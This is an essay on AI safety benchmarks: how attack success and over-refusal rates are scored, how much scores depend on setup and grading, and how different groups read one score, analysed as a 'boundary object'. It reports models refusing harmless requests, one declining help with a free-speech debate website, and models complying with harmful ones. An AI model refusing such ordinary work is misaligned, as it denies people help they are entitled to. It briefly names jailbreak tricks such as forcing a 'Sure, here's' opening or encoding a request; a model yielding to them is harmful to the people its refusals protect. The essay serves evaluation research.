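# AI safety benchmarks as shared objects between laboratories, product teams and the public

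## What a safety benchmark is and who uses its score

An AI safety benchmark is a fixed set of tests, plus a scoring rule, for comparing how AI models behave where harm is possible. Most of these models are large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A typical test item is a written request for something the model should not give, such as instructions for making a weapon. A tester sends every request to the model, a grader marks each reply, and the scoring rule turns the marks into a score, usually a percentage. AI companies publish these scores when they release a model.

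Many people besides the testers rely on benchmark results. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) notes that the results appear in companies' release criteria and marketing, outside critiques, procurement guidelines and policy debates. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) points out that, under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". An engineer, an official and a newspaper reader may all use the same score to make quite different decisions.

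*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) provides the definition that later writers tend to borrow. It defines a benchmark as one or more datasets combined with a metric, which represent some task or ability and which a community of researchers uses as a common way to compare methods. The metric counts each reply as a success or failure and reduces the counts to one number. Under this definition, if a company writes 400 dangerous requests and tries them on its own model, it has a test that becomes a benchmark only once other people adopt it.

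In everyday usage, "benchmark" has a looser meaning. A system card is a laboratory's report of its tests of a model at release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the name "Production Benchmarks" for the company's own set of difficult conversations, modelled on examples from real use.

### From computer purchasing to language models

The word "benchmark" comes from land surveying. Surveyors cut a horizontal groove into a fixed surface, rested a levelling rod on it and measured elevations from there. In computing, buyers were the first to want benchmarks. Raji and colleagues go back to 1962, when the Auerbach Corporation's Standard EDP (electronic data processing) Reports compared machines on prototype tasks, so that buyers didn't have to weigh up every feature of every vendor's computer. By 1976 the practice was common, and the US government was running libraries of mock programs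 on computers before it bought them. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) note in *More than Marketing?* that public buyers had to compare vendors fairly and thoroughly, while private firms could settle for something cheaper and less rigorous.

AI research adopted benchmarks later, largely through its main funder, the US military's research agency DARPA. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), senior language researchers recall an earlier period of "patient money", when DARPA asked for no deliverables and a demonstration succeeded if it astonished the people watching. But according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), researchers kept promising to solve translation or object recognition within months or a few years, and after repeated disappointments DARPA's staff had trouble telling whether anything had improved.

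DARPA introduced the Common Task Framework in the late 1980s. Every competitor gets the same training data, builds a system to perform the same narrow task, and submits it to a referee, who scores it on data the competitor has not seen. Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA did much to establish the method in speech recognition and machine translation. A DARPA speech programme produced TIMIT, which *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, counts among the first widely used benchmarks. Researchers who had been getting results twice a year could now check a change every hour. It is less clear when good scores became a condition of funding. One of the researchers in *To Build Our Future* attributes the condition to Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director only in 2001.

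These tests all measured how well a system did its job. Tests for bad behaviour in language models came decades later. BOLD (2021) tests for bias by giving a model openings from Wikipedia about different demographic groups to continue. ToxiGen (2022) is a collection of open and implied hate speech against particular groups, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model answers truthfully. The number of safety benchmarks has grown quickly since then. A survey by Röttger and colleagues, which Eriksson and colleagues cite, dates roughly 46% of the safety benchmarks it found to 2023 alone. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 of them.

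### Attacks, refusals and graders

The attack success rate is the share of attempts to obtain harmful help that succeed. Some attempts are plain requests. Others are jailbreaks, which try to get round a model's training to refuse. For example, the attacker might add an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's", or rewrite the request in a computer encoding. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines the grader, which it calls a "judge", as a function that takes a request and a reply and returns 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed. With one reply per request, the attack success rate is the sum of these values divided by the number of requests. The grader can be a person, a simple program that searches the reply for certain phrases, or another language model.

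The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. Over-refusal is the opposite mistake, the refusal of a harmless request. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, sort replies into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers, and then define two error rates:

- over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless request)
- harmful compliance rate = P(unsafe answer | harmful request)

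The bar means "given", so the two rates have different denominators and neither can be calculated from the other. A low refusal rate does not by itself prove harmful compliance, because a model can answer a harmful request safely, for example by explaining why the idea is bad.

Al Hasan and Biswas measured how often 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download, refused harmless requests and how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. They found almost no correlation between the two rates (r = −0.032). A sample of 21 models is too small to rule out a moderate relationship, but individual cases show that ranking models by refusal rate alone would be very misleading. On a benchmark called OR-Bench, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% of harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of harmful ones. Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of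 harmful ones. It declined to help someone set up a website for debate about freedom of speech. Airavata did badly on both measures, with 40.70% and 11.70%, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed under 1% on each.

Some published figures mix the two kinds of refusal. Beam's developers tested the model, which is also open-weight, on 100,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and it refused 2.3% of them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists this figure as over-refusal but acknowledges that the sample may include some harmful prompts. The right refusal rate may therefore be above zero, and nobody knows exactly what it is.

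A score also depends on the test setup, which is everything besides the test items that affects it: the model version, its instructions, any safety filters, the number of attempts and the grader. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports how often Fable 5.1 responded to harmful requests in seven languages without facilitating the harm. Through the API, the connection that programmers use, and with no standing instructions, it did so 94.67% of the time. On claude.ai, the consumer website, where every conversation includes standing instructions about safety, the same model did so 99.53% of the time. The failure rate was about eleven times lower without any retraining, while over-refusal rose slightly, from 0% to 0.34%. Neither setup included the additional safeguards in Anthropic's live products, so neither figure exactly describes what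 customers get.

### From a score to a claim about safety

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property in its name. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate its absence with a deliberately silly rule that counts a reply as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". The rule is precise enough that any two graders would agree on every reply, but the resulting score would have nothing to do with safety.

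Real failures of validity are harder to spot, and it helps to ask what a person would have to assume to get from the score to the conclusion. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurements M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, support an inference I. For a modest inference, the assumptions are familiar from statistics. If the test items are a random sample from a larger pool, there are enough of them, and the developer did not train the model on them, then the score is a fair estimate of how the model would do on the rest of the pool.

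Concluding that a model is safe is a much bigger inference. It holds only if the prompts in the pool resemble what people will really ask and the grader's definition of harm is sound. The score also has to track real-world harm, which is a strong assumption. Yu and colleagues warn that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the actual harm.

### Deciding what counts as harm

An accuracy score often doesn't need this last kind of argument. MNIST, an old benchmark for image recognition, asks a model to identify handwritten digits, and current methods get about 99.87% of them right. A badly written seven may be hard to read, but marking the answer doesn't require a value judgment. For a safety score, someone must first decide which replies are harmful. Yu and colleagues compare two OpenAI models several generations apart, GPT-2 and GPT-5. GPT-5 is plainly more capable, but a safety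 tester may judge it worse because it could help to design a weapon and GPT-2 could not.

Anthropic's results show how a grading decision affects a score. In one test, a user asked for a dose to inject. Fable 5.1 declined to name the dose but described in detail how to make an injection safer. Many people who work with drug users would probably call that good practice. Anthropic says its grading is deliberately conservative, and it marks many such replies as failures because they contain procedural detail, even when they discourage drug use. Illegal substances account for most of the gap of almost two percentage points between Fable 5.1 and the company's previous release. The gap would presumably shrink if the grading policy accepted harm reduction, even if every reply stayed the same.

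Whether a reply counts as safe also depends on the user. OpenAI counts a reply as safe if its policies do not disallow it, and those policies are stricter for people under 18 on subjects such as eating disorders. A reply that counts as safe for an adult could therefore be unsafe for a teenager.

Accuracy scores also involve value judgements. Eriksson and colleagues maintain that no benchmark is neutral, and somebody chose which images or sentences to test. In a test like MNIST, that choice is made before marking starts, whereas a safety test also requires a judgement about every reply. It is easier to see that a model has refused than to say whether an answer does harm. This may be part of why, when Al Hasan and Biswas had two different language models grade the same replies, the over-refusal figures were very stable but the verdicts on harmful compliance varied a good deal.

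### An invented score and four decisions

Suppose a laboratory sends 400 harmful requests to a new chatbot and the grader marks 5 of the replies as harmful help. The attack success rate is 5/400, or 1.25%.

An engineer deciding what to fix needs the five replies, because the percentage is nearly useless for that. If four of the replies came from the 20 requests about self-harm, the model fails 20% of the time on that subject and about 0.3% of the time on everything else, which points to one specific repair. The engineer would also want to rerun the five requests, because a model can answer the same request differently on another day, and to check the grader's work. If the grader wrongly marked one of the five replies as a failure, the corrected score would be 1%.

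The product manager must choose between releasing the chatbot, releasing it with extra filters, and waiting. The choice depends on how often real users will send requests like those in the test. If the product receives a million requests a day, one in 10,000 resembles the test items, and the model does as well on them as it did in the test, it will give harmful help about once a day. If one in 100 resembles them, it will do so 125 times a day. The manager also needs to know the over-refusal rate, since a chatbot that refused everything would have scored a perfect 0 out of 400. Finally, the manager needs to know whether the test setup included the filters that the product will have.

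A policy officer has to decide whether to sign a statement that the model meets some commitment. Suppose the company has promised a rate below 2%. The score is below that limit, but if the 400 requests are a random sample from a larger pool, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 2.9%, so the true rate could well be above it. The officer has to find out whether the promise covered only these 400 requests or the whole pool, whose definition of harm it assumed, and whether the tested version is the one on sale.

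A journalist deciding what to tell the public about trusting the chatbot would be wrong to write that one answer in eighty is harmful, because all 400 requests were attempts to get something harmful, unlike ordinary conversations. OpenAI gives the same caution about its own Production Benchmarks, whose error rates do not represent average use. The journalist should ask who wrote the requests and, above all, what the five harmful replies contained, since five crude insults and five workable recipes for a poison produce the same 1.25%. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review distinguish between levels of severity, so the published score often won't show how serious the replies were, and the journalist will have to ask the laboratory for them.

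## Boundary objects: how groups cooperate without agreeing

The engineer, product manager, policy officer and journalist who use the invented chatbot's score don't share a definition of safety, but they can still do their jobs. The best-known account of this kind of cooperation is *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989), by the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher of science James Griesemer. They studied a museum where scientists, hobbyists, trappers and a wealthy patron built one collection for different reasons. They called each of these groups a social world, meaning a group with its own work, aims and vocabulary. A boundary object is something that several social worlds use differently but still recognise as the same thing.

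### The museum at Berkeley

Annie Alexander, heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1908. She chose Joseph Grinnell, a zoologist who wanted to extend Darwin's theory of evolution, as its first director. Darwin had argued that natural selection fits animals to their surroundings but had said little about how the surroundings change, and Grinnell believed that those changes drove the process. He needed other people to help him collect detailed records of which animals lived together in a particular place at a particular time of year, and the work had to continue for decades so that later scientists could compare the records.

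Alexander had little interest in the theory. She saw California's wildlife disappearing as farms and towns spread, and she wanted to preserve and record it. She gave the museum more than 20,000 specimens, paid for its building and salaries, and approved its expenses in minute detail. The amateur collectors enjoyed camping and outwitting animals, and they hoped that working with scientists would make people take their conservation efforts seriously. Trappers mostly wanted money. In 1911 Alexander complained that it was almost impossible to get a trapper to kill an animal "without whacking him on the head", which broke the skull. The university's administrators wanted prestige and preferred that someone else pay for it. Alexander was annoyed when the university's president wrote about the museum in terms of dollars, but Grinnell told her not to resent it, because money was the common standard.

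A single dead animal could satisfy all these people. The trapper sold it, the amateur enjoyed a good trip and contributed to conservation, and Alexander saved a piece of California. For Grinnell it was evidence, provided it came with notes on where and when it was caught. One zoologist told Star and Griesemer that without a label "a specimen is just dead meat". From the specimens and notes, Grinnell's staff listed the species living in each place and mapped where their ranges overlapped, then laid maps of temperature, rainfall and similar factors over the first map. The closest matches suggested which feature of the environment limited where the animals could live. The collectors could supply the specimens and notes without knowing about this analysis.

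### Rules about how, and objects in common

Star and Griesemer credit the museum's success to standardized methods and boundary objects. Grinnell, who set the methods, told collectors to number every specimen from a trip in one series, whether it was a nest, an egg or an animal run over on the road. They had to record the exact location, including the altitude and county, and write the facts in a set order with proper punctuation. They also had to note details that seemed worthless, since nobody could predict what later scientists would need.

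These rules were strict, but a person who knew nothing about evolution could follow them. They specified how to collect but not why, so a collector and a biologist who disagreed about evolution never had to discuss it. Grinnell also had to keep the rules simple, because catching small animals and persuading farmers to part with them was already hard. Collectors who followed the rules got money or scientific recognition, and their camping trips changed little.

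Rules alone were not enough, according to Star and Griesemer. The groups also needed things that each could use on its own terms. Such a thing has to be adaptable enough to fit each group's work and stable enough for all of them to recognise. It stays loosely defined when the groups deal with each other, and each group defines it more tightly for its own use. Star and Griesemer describe four types, without claiming that the list is complete:

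- A repository is an ordered collection from which people take what they need. The museum was one. A visiting scientist could study the gophers without discussing with anyone else what the gophers were for.
- An ideal type is a description that is vague enough to apply widely and matches no single case exactly. The example is the species. No individual bird is the species, but a collector and a theorist can both use its name to talk about a bird.
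- Coincident boundaries are a common outline with different contents. The amateurs' maps of California showed campsites and trails, and the biologists' maps showed shaded "life zones". Both had the same state border.
- A standardized form is a document that makes reports from scattered people arrive in the same format. Collectors filled one in whenever they obtained an animal.

### What later users left out

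By 2010 the term had spread through medicine, organisation theory and information science. That year, in *This is Not a Boundary Object*, Star complained that most people who used it had kept only one of its three components, interpretive flexibility, which means that people can read the same thing in different ways. A map may lead one group to a campsite and another to an animal habitat. Star thought this was true of every object, so it could hardly set boundary objects apart. The second component is that the object's structure comes from the information and work that the groups need. The third is the movement between the loose version the groups share and the tighter versions they make for themselves.

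Geoffrey Bowker, Star's partner and frequent co-author, recalls in the preface to *Grenzobjekte und Medienforschung* (2017), a German collection of her papers, that for her the real question was when something is a boundary object. Her research on Victorian brain science provides an example. David Ferrier, a British physiologist, applied electric current to monkeys' brains to find out what each area did, then copied the areas onto a drawing of a human brain. Star compares this to explaining the traffic in Cleveland with a map of the Paris metro, but Ferrier's paper was a great success. Doctors and laboratory researchers could use the drawing to talk to each other, and each group adapted it when they needed an accurate map for an operation or for the study of brain injuries. The drawing was a boundary object because people moved between sharing it and adapting it for their own work.

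Audiences kept asking Star whether anything could be a boundary object, such as a word, a national flag or the Beatles. She answered that it could in certain circumstances, but that the concept was most useful for organisations, where people have working arrangements with one another. People interpret the American flag differently, but she was more interested in how the people who make, advertise and sell flags work together. A word on the Rosetta Stone might qualify if archaeologists and classicists were trying to interpret it together.

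Star noticed that administrators and regulators often try to control the movement between the shared version of a boundary object and the local ones, and to make all the versions the same. The result is a standard, a rule that fixes how people must make, measure or judge a thing and leaves little room for local meaning. Her example is digital mapping, where common coordinates and databases replaced maps that different groups had drawn in their own ways.

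Every standard leaves some cases that don't fit, and they end up under headings such as "none of the above". Star found one in the museum's archive, a dried-out bluebird in a box of expedition papers and receipts. With it was a letter from someone who had found the bird in the front yard and wanted to know what it was. Without a proper label or notes on its habitat, the bird was useless to a professional biologist, but Grinnell was also a birdwatcher and had kept it. Star thought people with cases like this sometimes band together and create new boundary objects, which administrators may later try to standardize in turn.

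### Neighbouring ideas

Boundary objects resemble several other concepts from the study of science, including the obligatory passage point described by the French sociologist Michel Callon. A person creates an obligatory passage point by redefining other people's problems so that they all have to come to that person for a solution. Star and Griesemer objected that this account takes only one party's point of view. At Berkeley, several parties were trying to make themselves indispensable at once. Collectors needed Grinnell for scientific recognition, but he needed their animals and Alexander's money. A safety test that every model must pass before release is an obligatory passage point, and it may also be a boundary object if the people involved can each use it in their own work.

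Bruno Latour's immutable mobile is an object that can travel a long way and still carry the same information. Star and Griesemer say that standardized forms produce such objects. A completed field form is useful to a distant biologist because nobody has altered it on the way. A boundary object, by contrast, is useful partly because the people who receive it can adapt it.

The historian Peter Galison used the term "trading zone" for a setting in which different kinds of physicists and engineers coordinate their work. They develop a simplified common language, much as traders develop pidgins, and can agree on an exchange without agreeing on what the exchanged things mean. A boundary object might be one of those things, but groups can use one without learning a common language, as Grinnell's trappers did.

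Joan Fujimura, a sociologist of science, wrote about standardized packages, which combine a theory with a set of standard techniques. Her main case was cancer research in the 1980s, when many laboratories adopted both the theory that certain genes cause cancer and the new methods for manipulating DNA. A package brings people closer to agreement than a boundary object does, because laboratories that adopt it tend to do similar experiments and interpret them similarly, whereas Grinnell's collectors adopted only his techniques.

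### The parts of a benchmark

Nobody seems to have published a study that applies boundary-object theory directly to benchmark scores, so the argument from here on relies on Star and Griesemer's definitions, not fieldwork. A related paper, *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026), examines regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision, and treats the AI system and the applicable regulation as the boundary objects.

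It makes sense to examine a benchmark in parts because, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* points out, the word can refer to a set of tasks, a scoring rule, a public comparison and sometimes a threshold for a decision. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) notes that engineers, regulators and journalists use benchmarks differently, but this only establishes interpretive flexibility. For each part, one also has to ask whether the groups can adapt it to their own work and still recognise it as the same thing, and whether they work together at all.

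The item bank, the stored collection of test requests, is a repository. An engineer can take out the requests about self-harm while a policy officer looks for any about weapons, without the two agreeing on what the collection is for. Lending out a gopher didn't change what the museum was, but removing requests from a benchmark can change its score. If somebody removed the invented benchmark's 20 requests about self-harm, which produced four of the five failures, the attack success rate would fall from 1.25% to about 0.26% with no change in the chatbot. People can therefore borrow from the bank freely only if the set used for scoring stays fixed. Some benchmark developers keep their items secret so that companies can't train models on them, which protects the score but prevents outsiders from using the bank as a repository.

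The grader fills in a scoring form for each reply, often with just a 1 or a 0. This form corresponds to the collectors' form, and it can lose information as Star found nineteenth-century medical records did. English doctors asked the families of people with epilepsy to record seizures on printed checklists. The families added notes in the margins about what they thought mattered, such as too much hot soup the day before or exposure to the night air, but the doctors disregarded them. A grader who marks a reply as safe but thinks it came very close to being harmful has the same problem as the families. If the form has a place for that comment, an engineer can use the comments while a policy officer uses the totals, whereas a bare 1 or 0 is much less useful to the engineer.

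The category "harmful request" probably fits the theory best. It is an ideal type, like the species. In a meeting between departments, everyone roughly understands the phrase, and then each department makes it precise for its own work. A lawyer may consult a statute, and an engineer may collect examples to train a filter. At the next meeting they can all return to the vague phrase. Star thought people had forgotten this movement between vague and precise meanings. Problems arise when somebody needs a precise definition and has only the vague one, for example when reading two companies' results as if both had counted the same things as harmful.

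### The word "safety"

Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, argues that AI safety itself is a boundary object, because different communities share a loose understanding of it without agreeing on a definition. Wang's main evidence is two American policy documents. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treats discrimination and bias as safety issues and recommends independent audits and limits on the use of data. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed, mainly addressed models that might cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage, so a model could satisfy either document and fail the other.

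These documents show disagreement about safety but no cooperation. Wang's better example is President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked. It put civil rights, disruption to jobs, biosecurity and the monitoring of foreign actors' model training under the same heading, so people with very different concerns could support it. That is closer to the Rosetta Stone case, because a specific piece of work brought them together.

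"Safety" is more like a very vague ideal type than a coincident boundary, which is a common outline that each group fills in differently. The collectors and the biologists at Berkeley drew the same border around California, whereas the Blueprint and SB 1047 disagree about where the border of safety is. Wang also thinks that the vagueness can hide political choices. His example is American restrictions on chip exports, which are mostly about competition with China. Once people describe them as a safety measure, they can easily overlook that rising tension with China may itself add to the danger.

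### The score on its own

It is less clear whether a bare score, such as 1.25%, is flexible enough to qualify as a boundary object. One can argue that it is, because two people in the invented example used the same score differently. The product manager multiplied it by an estimate of daily traffic, and the policy officer compared it with a promised limit of 2%.

But everything they added came from outside the score. A biologist could go back to a specimen and measure its bones, even if the person who caught it had never thought of doing so, whereas nobody can recover from "1.25%" the five harmful replies that the engineer needs. Star and Griesemer list several ways of dealing with conflicting views, including a "lowest common denominator" that meets each group's minimum demands, and a bare score is closer to that than to a boundary object.

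A benchmark score can also fail the other half of the definition, which requires a stable identity. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, reports that organisations use different protocols, graders, numbers of attempts and ways of reporting results. Two people quoting an attack success rate may therefore wrongly believe that they are discussing the same measurement. The number stays the same as it passes between groups, like one of Latour's immutable mobiles, but it keeps its meaning only if the test setup is passed on too. A score accompanied by its setup and the marked replies is a much better candidate for a boundary object than the number alone.

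*AILuminate* (2025) describes a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, that seems to address part of this problem. The benchmark gives a system a single overall grade to help nontechnical people with yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy the system or permit its use. It also gives a grade for each kind of hazard, so that people can reason about the system's strengths and weaknesses. An engineer can at least use the hazard grades to decide where to start looking.

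Safety scores have moved only part of the way from boundary object to standard. *EvalSafetyGap* credits two benchmarks, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, with standardizing important parts of safety and refusal testing, but found no single protocol that covers the several aspects of safety and that testers apply consistently to the leading models. Regulators who write a score into a rule would be turning it into a standard, the step that Star described.

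### Objects that one party designs

Star and Griesemer say that no individual or group engineered the museum's boundary objects, which emerged as people worked together. A benchmark usually has a designer, often the company whose model it tests. If boundary objects must emerge without a designer, hardly any benchmark qualifies.

Their own evidence suggests a weaker condition. Grinnell wrote the collecting rules, and he and Alexander deliberately chose California as the museum's territory, so one person can evidently design a good deal. But Grinnell couldn't decide for other people that his forms were worth filling in. They filled them in because doing so didn't interfere with their own activities and got them something they wanted.

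In the early 1990s, Star worked with a computer scientist on a system for biologists to share data about a worm's genome, but it failed to take hold. She visited more than forty laboratories to make sure the system suited their work, and biologists told her that they liked it and were using it. When she asked them to show her, some couldn't find it, said they were just about to use it, or said that the postdoc who used it was away that day. A laboratory that wants to know whether its benchmark has become a boundary object should be similarly wary of praise, and check whether the product and policy teams open the results and do anything differently because of them.

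*The Boundaries of Boundary Objects*, an online guide to the concept, suggests that boundary objects may be hard to engineer because designers concentrate on the object and neglect the process that produces it. The study of regulatory sandboxes tries to address this with the idea of a boundary negotiating artifact, a document or tool that helps groups work out what a shared object should mean before its meaning settles. A benchmark's designers could similarly let engineers, policy staff and outside experts argue over a draft of the grading rules.

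The public fits the theory less easily. The museum had a sign on its front door saying that it had no public exhibits, but Star and Griesemer still included the general public among its social worlds, because preserving the animals was enough for the public's purposes. Star later emphasized working arrangements, and by that standard including the public seems generous. Someone who reads a safety score in a newspaper has no working relationship with the laboratory and can't adapt the benchmark to any purpose. That reader is in much the same position as a person looking at a flag. A regulator, a large customer or an outside evaluator who deals with the laboratory regularly fits the theory much better.

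### Politics and power

According to doc.surf's encyclopedia article *boundary object*, Kimble, Grenier and Goglio-Primard (2010) criticise the usual notion of a boundary object as too mechanical. They think it ignores politics between groups, and that one has to ask why the people who chose an object wanted that one. In *The politics of boundary objects*, Huvila (2011) studied archaeological reports, which pass between communities with conflicting interests. He concluded that boundary objects help people create and maintain hegemony, meaning dominance that others come to accept as normal. In his view, making or reshaping a boundary object is "always an attempt to make a hegemonic intervention".

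Star and Griesemer partly anticipated this. They name coercion, silencing and the imposition of one group's representations as alternatives to boundary objects, and say a protocol that merely imposes one group's vision on the rest is sure to fail. Star and Bowker later restricted the concept to relatively equal groups. *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects (cont'd.)* explains that this excluded the weights and measures that colonial governments imposed. Huvila's "always" also seems too strong. If every shared object is a bid for dominance, it is hard to say how Grinnell's field form differs from a colonial measure, even though collectors could ignore the form and still go camping.

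The critics still have a good case, even about the museum. Star and Griesemer admit that their account has a managerial bias. The university's central archives held the director's and the patron's papers, but the traces of the many amateur collectors were scattered. The trappers appear mainly in Alexander's complaints about them. So most of the evidence that everyone was reasonably content comes from the two people who ran the museum.

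Restricting the theory to relatively equal groups saves it in the case of safety benchmarks by making it apply less often. A laboratory that writes the requests, chooses the setup and decides which results to publish has far more control than the people who rely on the score. Established benchmarks also have power. Eriksson and colleagues describe how hard it is for new ones to gain attention when competing with well-cited ones, and how the dominant ones reinforce some research goals and stifle others.

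Kimble and colleagues' question about motives is therefore worth asking about any published score, and so is the question of what the other parties can refuse. Alexander could stop paying Grinnell, and collectors could keep their animals. A large customer can decline to buy a model until it sees the failed replies, and a regulator with the legal power to demand them doesn't have to accept the laboratory's summary. An ordinary user can stop using the chatbot, but that won't get them the failed replies.

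## How engineers, product teams, policy staff and the public read one score

Star and Griesemer had to reconstruct the museum's working arrangements from an archive, but researchers can interview the people who use benchmark scores. In September 2024, Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used AI benchmarks at work or had decided not to. Their study covers benchmarks in general, not only safety benchmarks, but they asked people in research, product and policy the same questions.

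### Nineteen interviews

Hardy and colleagues recruited eight people in research, eight in product work and three in policy. They first approached people with known expertise, then asked them to recommend others and posted invitations on LinkedIn and X. The product group included a nurse and a venture capitalist as well as engineers. The team picked out 521 passages from 517 pages of transcripts. Several people labelled the passages by theme and met to settle disagreements. They used grounded theory, in which researchers build categories from what people say instead of starting with a hypothesis to test.

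All three groups used benchmarks to compare models. An engineer might check a new version against the old one, or see whether an added feature had made anything worse. In research, a better score was often all that mattered. One team leader said a paper wouldn't get published if it didn't beat the benchmark, and a PhD student said the goal in academia was "to just push the number higher".

Product and policy staff also needed to know whether the better model was good enough. A policy researcher said that to inform policy, he had to understand what AI systems can do in absolute terms. An engineer illustrated the difficulty with a legal benchmark on which every model scores between 70 and 80%. The score alone doesn't show whether people can already rely on these models or should wait for 95 or 99%. If humans get only 60%, the models are doing very well.

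Bad scores had more influence than good ones. A research engineer described a very poor result as a "hammer blow" that could end a project. A research scientist who built safety tests for a company said when a number got worse, his colleagues looked for the mistake, sometimes late at night, so they could swap in a better version before release. But he got very nervous when people said a benchmark result made a model ready to launch. A software developer had never seen anyone launch or hold back a product because of a benchmark. The labelled passages fit this picture. Ten describe a decision made directly from a benchmark result, and only three concern whether to use a model for a particular purpose, though these are counts of passages, not people.

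Readers have good reason to treat bad and good scores differently. If a chatbot gives harmful help in 5 of 400 tests, we know it can do so, even if we know nothing about its users. If it passes all 400, the result is reassuring only if the tests resemble what users will ask. Even then, a perfect score on 400 randomly chosen requests is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.75%.

The scientist who built safety tests couldn't use public ones, because his company defined safety by its own policy. A reply that one company allows may break another company's rules, so his model could have lost points on a public benchmark for following instructions. He also avoided reporting a single number, because when one measure improved, another often declined. He said this drove many of the developers "nuts" because they wanted one number to optimise.

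Hardy and colleagues explain the pattern with a theory that people tend to adopt a technology if it is easy to use, others expect them to use it, they have the support they need, and they believe it will do the job. Benchmarks generally met the first three conditions, but product and policy staff doubted that they did the job. Expectations alone can keep a benchmark in use. One PhD student said that people run benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, "because everyone uses them". The venture capitalist said public benchmarking had become "like propaganda".

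Nineteen interviews can show that people read scores in these ways, but not how common each way is. Only three interviewees represented policy, and the finding about company policy comes from one man. Sixteen of the 19 were men, few had rejected benchmarks, and none were journalists or ordinary users. The interviewees were also describing their own work to a researcher, which gave them a reason to sound careful.

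### Newer studies of the workplace

Other interviewers have heard much the same about public safety tests. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, spoke to 12 people whose job was to check whether language models demean or ignore social groups. All 12 had turned down public tests because they didn't fit the system being tested. One, for example, had needed tests for situations at work rather than casual chat. Another raised the same complaint about the missing absolute level, describing how they got a number from a test and then had to decide "when will this number become problematic?"

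For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five safety benchmark developers between November 2025 and January 2026. Those in industry did not use published benchmarks to evaluate the safety of their own companies' systems. They relied on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. One developer had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference but never really found out whether anyone had adopted it. Another suspected that companies publish safety benchmarks as part of a "PR campaign". Only one of the five regularly updated a benchmark after publishing it. Five people, mostly from the researchers' own network, would be weak evidence on their own, but their account agrees with the two earlier studies.

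Inside a company, a team may choose a score because other people can understand it. van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on top of existing language models. A data scientist working on content moderation said her team had picked the F1 score because it was the easiest way to have one number, even for people who didn't know what an F1 score was. It combines precision, the share of flagged posts that really break the rules, with recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the filter flags:

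F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose one filter has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, and another has the reverse. Both get an F1 score of 0.72. The first misses 40% of rule-breaking posts, while 40% of the posts the second flags are harmless. An executive can easily follow the score from month to month, but a moderator would find the two filters very different to work with.

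A researcher in the same study described a meeting at which her colleagues discovered that they had been "talking about completely different things". The designers and product managers meant the user's experience, and she and the AI engineers meant something else. They eventually settled on "groundedness", which is whether the customer's own documents support an answer. The product managers understood it best, and it was the measure people "were rejecting the least". This is very close to Star and Griesemer's lowest common denominator. The team still had not agreed on how to act on the score. When she asked what they would do if groundedness came out at 0.5, the best answer she got was that they would watch for trends. When she asked whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores, nobody answered.

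Seventeen of the 19 people in that study had trouble turning results into improvements. A low score may come from the model, its instructions, or the search system that finds documents for it, and the score doesn't show which. Many smaller companies don't yet have systematic results to work from. *AlphaEval* (2026) reports a survey of 27 AI companies connected with a startup accelerator. Seven had no explicit criteria for evaluating their products, and only three had structured test sets with automated scoring.

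Policy staff and engineers also want different information alongside a score. For *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) interviewed about a dozen technical and policy specialists. Nearly all the technical evaluators wanted the settings needed to rerun a test. The policy specialists wanted to know who had reported the result, and wanted a clear conclusion because policy staff have little time to piece one together. Ghosh and colleagues built a website that presents the same record in two ways. The research view lists the missing settings by name, and the summary view has a plain-language note that nobody documented how the tester prompted the model.

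This is a sensible design for a boundary object, since each group gets a version that suits its work and both versions are linked to the same record. But the site has no pass mark, by design, so it can't give policy staff the absolute level they told Hardy and colleagues they lacked. *AI Benchmarks*, a review of about 100 studies, is pessimistic about whether benchmarking can give policymakers the assurances they need.

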